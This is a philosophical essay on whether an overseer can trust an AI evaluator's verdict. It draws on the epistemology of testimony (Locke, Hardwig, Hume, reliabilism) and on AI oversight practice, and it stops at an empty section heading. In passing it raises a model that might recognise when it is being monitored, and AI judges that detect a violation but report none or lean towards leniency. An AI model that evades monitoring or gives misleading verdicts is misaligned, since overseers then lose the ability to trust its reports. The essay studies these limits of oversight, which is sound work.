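# Trusting an AI evaluator: testimony, knowledge and judgment of one's own

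## Depending on an AI evaluator's word

People who supervise AI systems increasingly use other AI systems to judge whether a piece of work is correct, safe or good. An AI system used this way is an *AI evaluator*. Its conclusion, with or without reasons, is a *verdict*, and the person who must decide whether to accept the verdict is the *overseer*. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and reasonable belief, have long asked what a person knows when she has only taken another person's word for something. The same question applies to an overseer who has only an AI evaluator's word.

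People ordinarily depend on what others tell them. Most have firm beliefs about the circulation of the blood and the laws they live under, though few have examined the circulation or read a fair sample of the laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains why this is puzzling. A speaker's word looks like weak ground for a belief, since speakers can lie, make mistakes or express themselves badly, and hearers seldom have time to check a speaker's competence or honesty. Someone who asks a stranger the way to a petrol station will soon find out whether the stranger was right, but an overseer who relies on an AI evaluator may never learn whether the evaluator was.

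### The safety analysis

Suppose a company wants to let a new AI model work inside its software systems. In a safety analysis of about two hundred pages, one AI argues that the model could not do serious damage there without the company's monitoring catching it. The overseer must decide whether the analysis is sound. She is competent and careful, but she has only a week, and in that time she can't rerun the tests it describes or follow all of its technical arguments. A second AI, the evaluator, reviews the whole document and reports no serious flaw.

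How good her position is depends on what comes with that report, and three variants of the case differ on exactly this.

- In the *bare-verdict variant* she has the words "no serious flaw" and nothing else.
- In the *track-record variant* she also has the evaluator's past verdicts, together with answers that people established in some other way. Say that specialists examined 200 earlier analyses and found 160 sound and 40 seriously flawed. The evaluator passed 156 of the sound ones and flagged 28 of the flawed ones.
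- In the *reasons variant* she has the verdict, the track record and, on top of them, reasons that she can follow: the argument rests on two assumptions about the monitoring, there is a test behind each, and the conclusion would survive the failure of either one.

Such a document can be seriously flawed even if every sentence in it is true. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that the overall argument missed the possibility that AI might substantially speed up AI research well before automating it completely. An overseer who checked a document like that line by line could find every line correct and still pass a bad argument. The claim "no serious flaw" is hard to spot-check because it also covers what the analysis leaves out.

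### Why overseers end up here

One reason people depend on an AI evaluator's word is the volume of work to be checked. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review became the bottleneck as Claude produced more code. People also review only a small share of the transcripts flagged in Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, one of the company's systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, go on to human reviewers.

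The other cause is difficulty, which more staff would not fix. *Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they could not assess unaided. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe the central problem as getting a dependable signal of quality when human supervision is scarce or less capable than the system being supervised. Expert labels are expensive, so developers also use AI models as judges, both to test other models and to train them. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which strong model judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time but also favoured answers because of their position or length, or because the judge itself had written them. In their own experiments, one AI judges another's answer with a critic's help, and the results depend partly on whether the judge treats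 the critic's words as "claims to verify" or as "testimony to summarize", a choice that human overseers also face.

A public example is the index in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that, as Mint explains, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person gives a general instruction and keeps watch while the AI does most of the job. Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

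Anthropic's own models made the ratings from internal records that included Slack messages. A member of the public who believes the 26% figure therefore relies on Anthropic for what its models concluded, and on the models for what the records show. Her position is close to the bare-verdict variant. Anthropic has acknowledged the risk in using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes, and it plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. A Korean-language summary of the post, Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), says outside verification of the index would require a method common to all developers and a check of the judging model by third parties or by another company's model. Such a check would move the public somewhat closer to the track-record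 variant.

It would not end the dependence, because the public would then be relying on whoever did the checking. Readers faced much the same difficulty with human evaluators two months later, over the related question of how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential data and interviews with staff. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where they are taking its word.

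### The terms, applied to the case

*Testimony*, in the broad sense, is telling someone that something is so, considered as a source of belief. The evaluator's "no serious flaw" is testimony in this sense. A stricter sense requires a speaker who asserts something and takes responsibility for its truth, and whether an AI can do this is disputed.

*Deference* is believing something because a source says so, without having weighed the reasons for it. If the overseer accepts the verdict in the bare-verdict variant, she can only be deferring. In the reasons variant, she may or may not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry distinguishes the source a belief came from and the source that now sustains it. Mary says that Joan is in Arkansas, then a postcard from Joan arrives, and the belief no longer depends on Mary's word. Reasons can similarly sustain the overseer's belief in the verdict,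 provided that she works through them. But she may instead skim them, find them impressive and go on believing the verdict because the evaluator gave it. Some of the reasons are also further testimony. She can follow the thought that each assumption has a test behind it, but she has only the two AIs' word that anyone ran the tests. Working through the reasons therefore reduces but does not eliminate her *epistemic dependence*, her reliance on another for a belief whose supporting evidence she does not have or cannot assess.

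*Justification* is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, as opposed to merely true. One common proposal is that a hearer needs very little of it to believe what she is told. The encyclopedia entry states a default rule that, under normal conditions, a hearer may properly accept what a speaker asserts unless she has a special reason to object. But the entry applies the rule chiefly to simple exchanges about easily known matters, such as the time or the way to the station, and sets aside expert and professional testimony. The soundness of a two-hundred-page analysis is not easily known, so the overseer cannot assume the rule covers her case. *Reductionists* about testimony hold that her justification must come from elsewhere, for instance from experience of how often such sources are right. On their view, it depends mostly on the track record, and a bare verdict from an unfamiliar system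 gives her little reason to believe it. *Anti-reductionists* hold that being told something can justify belief in its own right. Their position helps the overseer only if it extends to a machine's verdict on a hard technical question.

*Reliability* is the share of a source's verdicts that are right on a stated kind of question, and the same record can give different figures for different kinds. The evaluator in the example was right about 184 of 200 analyses, or 92%. When it reported no serious flaw, which it did 168 times, it was right 156 times, or about 93%. But of the 40 analyses that did have a serious flaw, it missed 12, or 30%. An overseer who hears only "92% accurate" would not know how often the evaluator misses serious flaws.

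Establishing an AI evaluator's track record requires checking its judgments against something independent. In a study of its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic had a model sort work sessions by type and then compared the labels with automatically recorded data. More than 90% of the sessions the model labelled as creating or modifying code did show changes to code. No comparable record shows whether a safety argument is sound. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic advises validating AI graders in safety testing against human experts, which works to the extent that the experts can judge the work themselves.

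A *defeater* is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The plainest kind contradicts the verdict, as when a colleague finds a flaw in the analysis. Another kind gives a reason to doubt that the verdict is a reliable guide to the truth, without identifying a flaw in the analysis. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. A user asked an AI whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The AI called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. When the researchers had Claude Haiku 5.5 judge this response against a single rule on regulated advice, it found a violation. When it judged the same response against the full ruleset containing that rule, it reported no major violations. The inconsistency was almost always towards leniency, and it grew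 with the size of the ruleset in every model they tested.

Suppose that the evaluator checked the safety analysis against a long list of requirements in a single pass. Once the overseer learns of this result, she has less reason to trust the verdict of "no serious flaw", although she has found nothing wrong with the analysis. She can regain some of that trust by having the evaluator check the requirements one at a time.

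*Knowledge* requires more than justification. Philosophers disagree over its exact definition, but nearly all agree that a person can know only what is true, and most add that she must not be right by luck. Suppose a software fault cut the document off at page 90, so that the evaluator's verdict covered less than half of it, but the analysis happens to be sound throughout. The overseer has evidence of the evaluator's good track record and sees no sign of the fault, so her belief that the analysis is sound is both justified and true. But most philosophers would deny that she knows it is sound, because she would have received the same verdict if page 150 had contained a fatal error.

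*Understanding* is grasping why something is so, well enough to explain it and to handle similar cases. Suppose the company switches off one of its monitors. If the overseer understands the analysis, she should be able to tell whether its conclusion still holds without going back to the evaluator. She might manage this in the reasons variant, but in the bare-verdict and track-record variants she has no reasoning to work from.

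### Three questions in one

Asking whether an overseer can trust an AI evaluator combines three questions with different answers: whether she is justified in accepting its verdict, whether she knows the verdict is right, and whether she has judged the matter herself.

The first two questions have different answers in the case of the truncated document, where she is justified but does not know. The 12 flawed analyses that the evaluator passed show this more clearly, since an overseer who accepted one of those verdicts because of the evaluator's record was reasonable but wrong. The third question, whether the judgment is her own, is separate from both. Suppose that she ignores the evaluator, spends her week reading all two hundred pages and finds the argument convincing because it never raises the possibility that defeats it. Her judgment is then entirely her own, but mistaken. Or suppose that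 she accepts the verdict of an evaluator that is very rarely wrong about such documents. On some views she then knows that the analysis is sound, although she has judged, at most, that the evaluator is worth believing.

The importance of the third question depends on why someone wants a human in the loop. It may hardly matter if the aim is for the company to act on correct conclusions. But if the aim is for a person to have considered the analysis on its merits, even an excellent track record can't achieve that.

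Five views from the philosophy of testimony and expertise bear on the overseer's position.

1. On the own-grounds view, she knows that the analysis is sound only if she has the evidence for it and can assess it herself, a demand that the philosopher John Hardwig examined for laypeople who rely on experts.
2. On the reliability view, accepting the verdict gives her knowledge if the evaluator is in fact right often enough about analyses of this kind and she has no defeater.
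3. On the trust view, testimony gives knowledge because a speaker vouches for what he says and the hearer trusts him, so the overseer's case turns on whether an AI can vouch for anything.
4. On the preemption view, if the evaluator is the better judge of such analyses, its verdict should replace her own reasons for thinking the analysis sound or unsound, and she should not add the two together.
5. On the understanding view, testimony can let her know that the analysis is sound but cannot by itself give her a grasp of why it is.

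Some of these views are compatible. Someone can hold that a reliable evaluator gives the overseer knowledge but leaves her without understanding. The own-grounds view and the reliability view conflict, most directly over the track-record variant. A defender of the own-grounds view will say that the overseer knows only a fact about the evaluator, that it is right about 93% of the time when it passes an analysis. A defender of the reliability view will say that, if the evaluator is good enough, she can also know that the analysis is sound.

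## The view that knowing requires one's own grounds

The English philosopher John Locke gave the own-grounds view its best-known statement in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He thought we might as reasonably hope to see with other people's eyes as to know by other people's understandings. He wrote that the "floating of other mens Opinions in our brains" makes us no more knowing, even if the opinions happen to be true. In his view, someone who accepts a truth out of respect for a great name has only an opinion, although the person who worked it out has knowledge. Locke compared borrowed opinions to fairy money, which is gold in the giver's hand but turns to leaves when the receiver tries to use it.

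The comparison fits the overseer quite well. She can repeat that the analysis is sound. But if a colleague objects that the new model might recognise when the company is monitoring it, she can't tell whether the objection is good, or whether the document already answers it on page 120.

A much older argument concerns whether she could tell that the evaluator is worth believing. In Plato's *Charmides* (translated 1927), Socrates questions Critias, who has defined temperance as a "science of science", a general ability to tell knowledge from ignorance in oneself and others. If people had this ability, they could leave each task to someone who knew how to do it, and households and cities would run without error. Socrates doubts that the ability would achieve this. To tell a real doctor from a pretender, an examiner has to check whether the man's claims about health and disease are true and whether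 his treatments are right, and only someone trained in medicine can check either. So a doctor can recognise another doctor, as craftsmen can usually recognise others in their craft, but a layperson can't.

Put together, the two arguments run as follows.

1. To know something that evidence settles, a person must have the evidence and grasp how it supports the conclusion.
2. A hearer who relies on a speaker's word has only that word. She lacks the speaker's evidence and, without the speaker's expertise, she can't establish that the speaker has any.
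3. So the hearer has at most a true opinion.

There is a decent argument for the first premise, though it can look like a mere demand for high standards. Suppose that fifty more people at the company accept the evaluator's verdict without looking at the analysis. The case for the analysis being sound is exactly as strong as it was before. If all fifty now know that it is sound, then knowledge has spread through the company without anyone finding out more about the tests or the reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Plato and Locke also ranked testimony low for a simpler reason, because the hearer does not check the report for herself.

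### Hardwig's reply

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, accepted much of this view, agreeing that a layperson who takes an expert's word has no evidence for what the expert says. But he argued in four steps that this does not make the layperson's belief irrational.

1. An expert, A, has good reasons to believe some proposition p, because A has carried out the inquiry that p requires.
2. A layperson, B, has not carried out that inquiry and may lack the training or talent ever to do so. B may be unable to assess A's evidence, or even to understand it.
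3. B can nevertheless have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, since B can have grounds for thinking that A did the inquiry.
4. B's belief in p is therefore rational, although B has no evidence for p.

A follower of Locke will resist the last step. Hardwig defends it by arguing that in any complex culture, people collectively know far more that bears on each person's beliefs than any individual could learn. If rational belief required having the evidence oneself, people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew. He also thinks that a person can think for herself on a few chosen subjects, but that someone who tried to do so on every subject would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" beliefs. Checking one expert by asking others does not restore her independence, because she then depends on the others.

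Hardwig extends the argument from rational belief to knowledge using a physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors, which reported how often a beam of high-energy photons produced short-lived "charmed" particles. William Bugg, one of the authors, told him that the team spent about 50 person-years building and improving equipment, and that about 50 physicists then spent perhaps 50 more collecting data. Five groups in different regions divided up the analysis. They measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that involved charmed particles, and one group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years on its third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the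 experiment.

The example is extreme, as Hardwig admits, but the structure is common. Rolin writes in *Trust in Science* that much scientific knowledge is possible only through teamwork, because gathering and analysing the evidence would take one person too long or cost too much. Hardwig reduces the structure to a short chain of five researchers. A knows that m, and B knows that n. C takes A's word for m and works out that o follows. D takes B's word for n and C's word for o, and works out that p follows. E takes D's word for p. If this is the only way to find out that p, nobody in the chain has all the evidence for it.

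Hardwig thinks that people do know p in such cases, and he offers two ways to explain this. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the group knows p, and no single person does. He suggests that the second option may be easier to accept because it keeps the old requirement that a knower must have the evidence. But that option doesn't support the claim that the overseer herself knows.

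### Whether an expert's word is evidence

Hardwig's claim that B has no evidence for p at all seems odd, since courts and most epistemologists treat expert testimony as evidence. His argument resembles the example of the fifty employees. He says that the case for p gets no stronger when B discovers that A has evidence for it, and that a chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence. He adds a case in which A has evidence for p and another expert has evidence against it. A's evidence counts against the other expert's evidence, he says, but B's reasons for trusting A do not.

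Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, replied that if B has good reason to believe that A has good reason to believe p, B's reason is itself evidence for p, and that Hardwig's arguments against this are inconclusive at best. Moretti (2015), in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, made this reply precise. Hardwig defines evidence for p as anything that counts towards establishing that p is true. Moretti interprets this in terms of probability, so that one thing is evidence for another, for a given person, if learning the first should raise her confidence in the second. Let E be the fact that an expert has asserted p, and K the proposition that the expert has evidence good enough to support believing p. Then E is evidence for p if three conditions hold.

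- The assertion makes it more probable that the expert has such evidence: Pr(K | E) > Pr(K).
- The expert's having such evidence makes p more probable: Pr(p | K) > Pr(p).
- Once the hearer has settled whether K is true, learning of the assertion does not lower her confidence in p: Pr(p | E and K) ≥ Pr(p | K), and Pr(p | E and not-K) ≥ Pr(p | not-K).

The result follows because the hearer's confidence in p is an average of how probable p is if the expert has good evidence and how probable it is if the expert does not, weighted by the probabilities of those two situations. The assertion raises this average because it makes the first situation, in which p is more probable, more probable itself, and by the third condition it makes p no less probable in either situation.

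Moretti argues that all three conditions hold in ordinary cases of expert testimony in mathematics and natural science, though they can fail. He imagines an expert who speaks publicly about p only after colleagues have found some weak evidence against it, so the fact that the expert has spoken is itself weak evidence against p. The overseer could be in a similar position if the company sent analyses to the evaluator only after an engineer had raised a doubt.

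In the track-record variant, 80% of the earlier analyses were sound, so before the overseer hears the verdict she might put the chance that a new one is sound at 80%. If the new analysis resembles the earlier ones, she can raise that figure to about 93% after the evaluator passes it, because that is the share of passed analyses that were sound. The verdict is therefore evidence for her that the analysis is sound, even if she hasn't read any of it.

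Hardwig might answer that he meant the evidence available to the community. Moretti concedes that on this reading the claim is true, since testimony only passes reasons between people and adds none to those they jointly have. But he thinks the claim then loses most of its interest, because hardly anyone who calls testimony evidence means the community's evidence. The distinction also explains the case of the fifty employees. Each has gained evidence that the analysis is sound, although the company as a whole has gained none.

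The objection raises a second problem. Hardwig himself stresses that experts constantly rely on other experts. If testimony is never evidence, then an expert who learned p from a colleague has no evidence for p, and a layperson who believes that the expert has such evidence is mistaken. Almassi and Moretti both find this hard to square with Hardwig's explanation of why trusting experts is rational. The evaluator is in the same position as the expert who relies on a colleague. It has reviewed the document, so it may have good grounds for its verdict on the reasoning, but it has only the document's report that someone ran the tests and got the stated results. The overseer shouldn't treat the verdict as a check on the test data unless the evaluator also had access to that data.

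Almassi and Moretti seem to be right that an expert's word can be evidence for an individual hearer, so Hardwig conceded too much to Locke by denying it. This does not refute the own-grounds view, because its defender can accept that the verdict is evidence and still insist that knowing requires a different kind, evidence that shows why the analysis is sound. She can add that one in fourteen of the analyses the evaluator passed had a serious flaw.

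### Competence and character

In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig defended the principle that if one person knows that another knows p, then she knows p too. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, points out that this principle may be close to trivial, because whatever anyone knows is true. If the overseer knows that a specialist knows the analysis is sound, she can infer that it is sound, and people are usually assumed to know what they correctly infer from things they know. It is harder to explain how she could know that the specialist knows. Plato's argument supports the own-grounds view more than Locke's does here, because it gives a reason to think that she would need the specialist's own expertise to find out. Hardwig had already conceded in 1985 that a layperson's questions would expose only the more obvious quacks.

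His answer in 1991 was that people rely on trust. As Kappel reconstructs it, a trustworthy source reports its beliefs truthfully and is both competent and conscientious in forming them. Scientists usually can't confirm this about colleagues in other specialties. Self-interest doesn't guarantee trustworthiness either, since cheats may escape detection and many researchers deal with each other too seldom for a bad reputation to harm them much. A scientific community therefore has no alternative to trust, "including trust in the character of its members". The trust also has to be deserved, because an untrustworthy speaker's word gives the hearer no good reason to believe what he says, whatever she thinks of him.

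Cases of fraud support Hardwig on this point and count somewhat against Plato. The University of Notre Dame's *Epistemic Trust* describes misconduct cases, collected by the philosopher Hanne Andersen, in which junior scientists apparently fabricated data and their senior co-authors had simply trusted the wrong person. The senior scientists presumably knew the subject well enough to recognise a fellow craftsman. They could have judged whether the methods made sense, but they could not have learned from this whether the data were real.

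Hardwig noted in 1985 that suspicions about character matter more to laypeople than to experts. A layperson can reasonably refuse to believe an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is covering for colleagues or won't admit a mistake. Experts have less reason to worry about such faults because they can test a biased colleague's argument on its merits. The overseer can't do that here, so she has the layperson's reasons to worry. Whether or not an AI can have a character, evidence that it can find a flaw does not show that it will report one. The judge model in the melatonin example could find the violation but did not report it when it applied the whole ruleset.

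### The bare verdict

In the bare-verdict variant, the overseer has three words from a system she knows nothing about. Locke would say she has at best a true opinion. Hardwig's defence of relying on experts does not help her, because it requires her to have good reasons to believe that the source has good reasons, and she has none. A patient seeing an unfamiliar doctor usually has more to go on, such as a referral or other doctors she can ask. Hardwig allows that rational deference is impossible for someone who cannot find out who the experts are.

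Moretti's argument doesn't help the overseer either. His layperson knows from ordinary background knowledge that people who assert things as experts usually have grounds for them. The overseer has no comparable experience of this evaluator. If it would return "no serious flaw" for any document of the right length and format, the verdict should not change her confidence. She may know something about how well AI evaluators perform in general, which would give her some reason to believe this one, but then she would not be relying on the verdict alone.

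The own-grounds view and Hardwig's position differ when the overseer has the evaluator's track record. Hardwig would probably let the record count, though it fits his account awkwardly. He defines an expert by sustained and relevant inquiry, and deliberately not by how often the expert is right, which is what a track record shows. The record could look good even if the evaluator had relied on some superficial feature that sound analyses happened to share. The overseer would then have reason to believe the verdict but no reason to think that the evaluator had done the inquiry.

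### The price of self-reliance, and what is left of it

The own-grounds view is consistent, and Hardwig admits that a "courageous enough" epistemologist could keep it. But she would have to say that most of science and medicine is well-founded opinion rather than knowledge. None of the 99 physicists would have known what their paper reported. A doctor who prescribes a drug based on published trials would not know that it works, since she has taken the trial teams' word for the data.

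Someone might accept this and say that knowledge is rare. Locke, who was writing about what people know in the sciences, may have been content with that. But then little in the view is specific to AI evaluators. If a panel of human specialists had spent a month on the safety analysis and told the overseer that it was sound, she wouldn't know that either. Because almost nobody meets this standard, it doesn't help her decide whom to believe by Friday.

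Two points still hold. The first is Hardwig's own observation that a chain of people taking one another's word must end with someone who has the evidence. If the overseer relies on the evaluator, and the evaluator relied on the document's account of its tests, someone must still have looked at the tests.

The second concerns people whose job is to provide an independent opinion. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén argues that the ideal of not relying on other people's say-so is unsuitable as a rule for everyone but appropriate for those who serve as experts. The overseer may well be serving as one. If she signs under the evaluator's verdict only because of that verdict, the company's board may think it has two assessments of the analysis when it has one. She can reasonably accept the verdict without checking the analysis, but she should tell the board that she hasn't checked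 it.

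## The view that a reliable evaluator is enough

Someone who reads 21 degrees off a good thermometer knows the temperature, even if she doesn't understand how it works. Defenders of the reliability view think an overseer can learn from an AI evaluator in much the same way if it is right often enough. They disagree about whether the overseer also needs a reason to think the evaluator is reliable.

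### Hume's demand for experience

The Scottish philosopher David Hume held that she does. In *Of Miracles* (1748, reprinted 1910), he argued that nothing in testimony itself connects it with the truth. People believe witnesses because they have found by experience that reports usually match the facts, and that people mostly remember well, are inclined to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying. Without this experience, he thought, nobody would trust human testimony at all.

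Hume weighed testimony the way he weighed experiments. He thought a hundred favourable cases against fifty unfavourable ones justify only a doubtful expectation, while a hundred against one justify a fairly strong assurance. In the track-record variant, thirteen of the evaluator's passes were right for every one that was wrong, a ratio between those in his two examples.

He added that testimony to an unusual fact carries less weight, because the hearer's experience of the world then counts against her experience of witnesses. The same is true of the overseer's evaluator, which passed 97.5% of the sound analyses and 30% of the flawed ones. A pass was right about 93% of the time, partly because four in five of the analyses were sound. If the next thousand came from a hastier team and only one in five was sound, the same evaluator would pass about 195 of the 200 sound ones and 240 of the 800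 flawed ones. A pass would then be right only 45% of the time.

Philosophers dispute how much experience a reductionist like Hume should require. *Global* reductionists hold that people have good reason to trust testimony in general, and that their trust in particular speakers derives from this. *Local* reductionists require only reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular matter. According to O'Brien (2020), in *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony*, C. A. J. Coady took Hume to be a global reductionist, but Hume's discussion of historical testimony suggests that he was not a "Humean" in this sense. The overseer needs local reasons either way, because she can infer little about a machine from her experience of people's honesty and shame.

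The track record is a local reason, though most of it reaches her as testimony too. Specialists told her which of the 200 analyses were sound, and someone else told her how the evaluator had judged them. To meet Hume's requirement, she must therefore rely on her experience of specialists and record-keepers like these, which is probably much greater than her experience of the evaluator.

### Reliability she need not know about

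*Process reliabilism*, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, drops Hume's requirement. On this theory, a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, whether or not the believer knows this. Most versions also require that the believer have no defeater.

Process reliabilism and Hume's view disagree about two cases. In the first, the overseer has read a reliable evaluator's track record, a colleague has not, and both accept the same verdict. For Hume only the overseer is justified, but a process reliabilist can say that both are, because the same reliable evaluator produced both beliefs. In the second, the evaluator is poor and someone has forged its record well enough to deceive any careful reader. Hume would find the overseer's belief reasonable given her experience, but under process reliabilism it is not justified, because an unreliable source produced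 it.

### Why the evaluator need not be transparent

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person if she does not know every part of it that affects whether the result is right. Nobody can survey the computation behind a neural network's output line by line, as a mathematician can survey a proof. One response is to demand transparency, meaning that people should believe an output only when someone can show how the algorithm arrived at it.

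Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that transparency tools can't provide this. Suppose one algorithm classifies skin lesions and a second program explains its classifications by the size, shape and colour of the mole. The doctor gets an appealing picture, perhaps a heatmap, but no reason yet to believe that it matches what the first algorithm did. The second program may have ignored variables that mattered, and it is also opaque, so the doctor needs a reason to trust it too.

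Testing the explanations can end this regress, but that favours the reliabilist. If the second program attributes a diagnosis to the mole's colour, researchers can alter the colour and see whether the diagnosis changes. The doctor would then rely on the explanations because they had passed such tests, even though no one had surveyed the program that produced them. Durán and Jongsma accept that transparency, combined with other things, can contribute to reliability. If an evaluator describes how it reached its verdict, someone would have to test the accuracy of that description too.

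In *Beyond transparency*, Juan Durán (2025) develops the alternative, which he calls *computational reliabilism*. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and a reliable algorithm is one that produces true outputs most of the time. Reliability in this sense is a propensity to be right in most of an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet. He asks for three types of *reliability indicator*.

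- Technical performance includes low error rates, validation against independent data and the use of methods that have worked before. Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose badly tested software led to radiation overdoses, did poorly here.
- Scientific practice concerns whether the algorithm draws on the concepts and theories of its field, and whether people with the right expertise helped to build it.
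- Social scrutiny is the work of other people who debate the outputs, test them and try to replicate them. The AI system BenevolentAI identified an arthritis drug, baricitinib, as a treatment for Covid-19. Other scientists then warned that it could harm patients with weak immune systems, and BenevolentAI's researchers accepted limits on where its output held.

Durán does not think high accuracy is enough. His main example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. They measured its accuracy at about 95%. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result did not come from overfitting. Durán still denies that anyone could justifiably believe that a man is a criminal on this basis. The network used features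 such as the curve of the mouth, and nothing connected it to any theory of crime.

This is awkward for a reliabilist. If the network would be right about 95% of new faces, it produces true outputs most of the time, and it is hard to see what else a reliabilist could require. Durán offers a better explanation in a footnote, where he wonders whether the accuracy would hold on a larger and more varied set of photographs. On that reading, the indicators matter because they are evidence that a good score will last. The overseer can use them in the same way. She should give the evaluator's record more weight if people who understand monitoring helped design the tests, and if outsiders have tried to get flawed analyses past the evaluator.

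A single output gets its justification from the algorithm that produced it. Durán and Jongsma imagine a system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right because dose-AI is reliable, and they need no separate account of that calculation. Similarly, the overseer would be justified in believing that this analysis is sound because an evaluator that is reliable about such analyses passed it.

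This justifies her belief but does not settle what she should do. In another of Durán and Jongsma's examples, an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. For the sake of safety, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The overseer could likewise accept a verdict that is 93% likely to be right and still reject the new model, because a 7% chance of a serious flaw is too high.

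### Human experts are opaque too

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, builds on Hardwig to argue that relying on an evaluator nobody can see into need not be reckless, since laypeople do much the same whenever they consult a specialist. Patients reasonably rely on doctors whose reasoning they can't fully follow, because they know that institutions certify doctors and can take away their licences. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) similarly notes that people's minds are often opaque to each other, and sometimes even to themselves. Ross concludes that people value transparency largely as a stand-in for trustworthiness, which they might establish by other means.

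The comparison is good but incomplete. A doctor's reasoning is opaque to her patient but much less so to other doctors, who can question it. Ross acknowledges that with the most complex AI models, there may be nobody who understands what each piece of data contributed to an output.

She is also cautious about the institutions. Society learned to trust its ways of certifying experts because they mostly worked over a long history, whereas its engagement with opaque AI has a "short and checkered past". She speculates that an AI's history might be measured in epochs, or passes through its training data, so that a few years could count as a very long history. But epochs don't test whether the system's verdicts hold up in use, so even a large number of them can't replace a track record. Her other proposal is more promising. Developers could build several models with different designs and training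 data, and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

### A thermometer in the head

The philosopher Keith Lehrer devised a well-known case against process reliabilism. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's brain that measures the temperature very accurately and gives him correct thoughts about it. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks a thermometer. His belief that it is 104 degrees is true, and the process behind it is reliable. But Lehrer says that Mr Truetemp surely doesn't know the temperature, since he has no idea whether such thoughts are reliable.

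An overseer who sees only the evaluator's verdict could be in the same position. Suppose the evaluator is right about 99% of such analyses, but she has no evidence of this. She reads "no serious flaw" and believes it. According to the simplest form of process reliabilism, she knows the analysis is sound if it is in fact sound. Hume would agree with Lehrer that she doesn't know this.

One reply is that Lehrer left too much out of his story. *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* draws on studies of real people who acquired new perceptual faculties, and argues that Truetemp would have needed reorganised neural circuitry and new cognitive skills as well as a device. If so, readers who imagine strange thoughts popping into an otherwise unchanged head have the wrong case in mind. This reply may defend Truetemp's claim to knowledge, but it doesn't help the overseer, who has acquired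 no new faculty and reads the verdict on a screen, from a source she knows nothing about.

Others doubt the intuition itself. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, found that people's answers about Truetemp depended on which other cases they had considered. Those who first read about a clear case of knowledge were less willing to say that he knew the temperature than those who read his case first. This is a reason to put less weight on Lehrer's "surely not", though it is not evidence that Truetemp does know.

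Process reliabilists can also use the condition about defeaters. Most overseers have heard that AI judges make mistakes, and some will know of the judge model that missed a violation when it applied a whole ruleset. An overseer who knows this and has no evidence to counter it has a reason to doubt a bare verdict, even if her own evaluator is excellent. So the view has to credit knowledge only to an overseer who has never come across a reason for doubt. That result is still odd, because it makes ignorance an advantage.

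A compromise is to recognise two kinds of knowledge. UC Davis' *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7* suggest, following the philosopher Ernest Sosa, that Lehrer was analysing *reflective knowledge* while reliabilists were explaining *animal knowledge*, which a creature can have without any view about how it got its information. Truetemp would then have animal knowledge of the temperature, and an overseer given only a verdict by a reliable evaluator might have animal knowledge that the analysis is sound. But her job is to decide whether to accept the verdict, and perhaps to defend that decision to the board. She can't do this without some view of the evaluator's reliability, so in practice she needs what Hume asked for.

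### Which kind of task?

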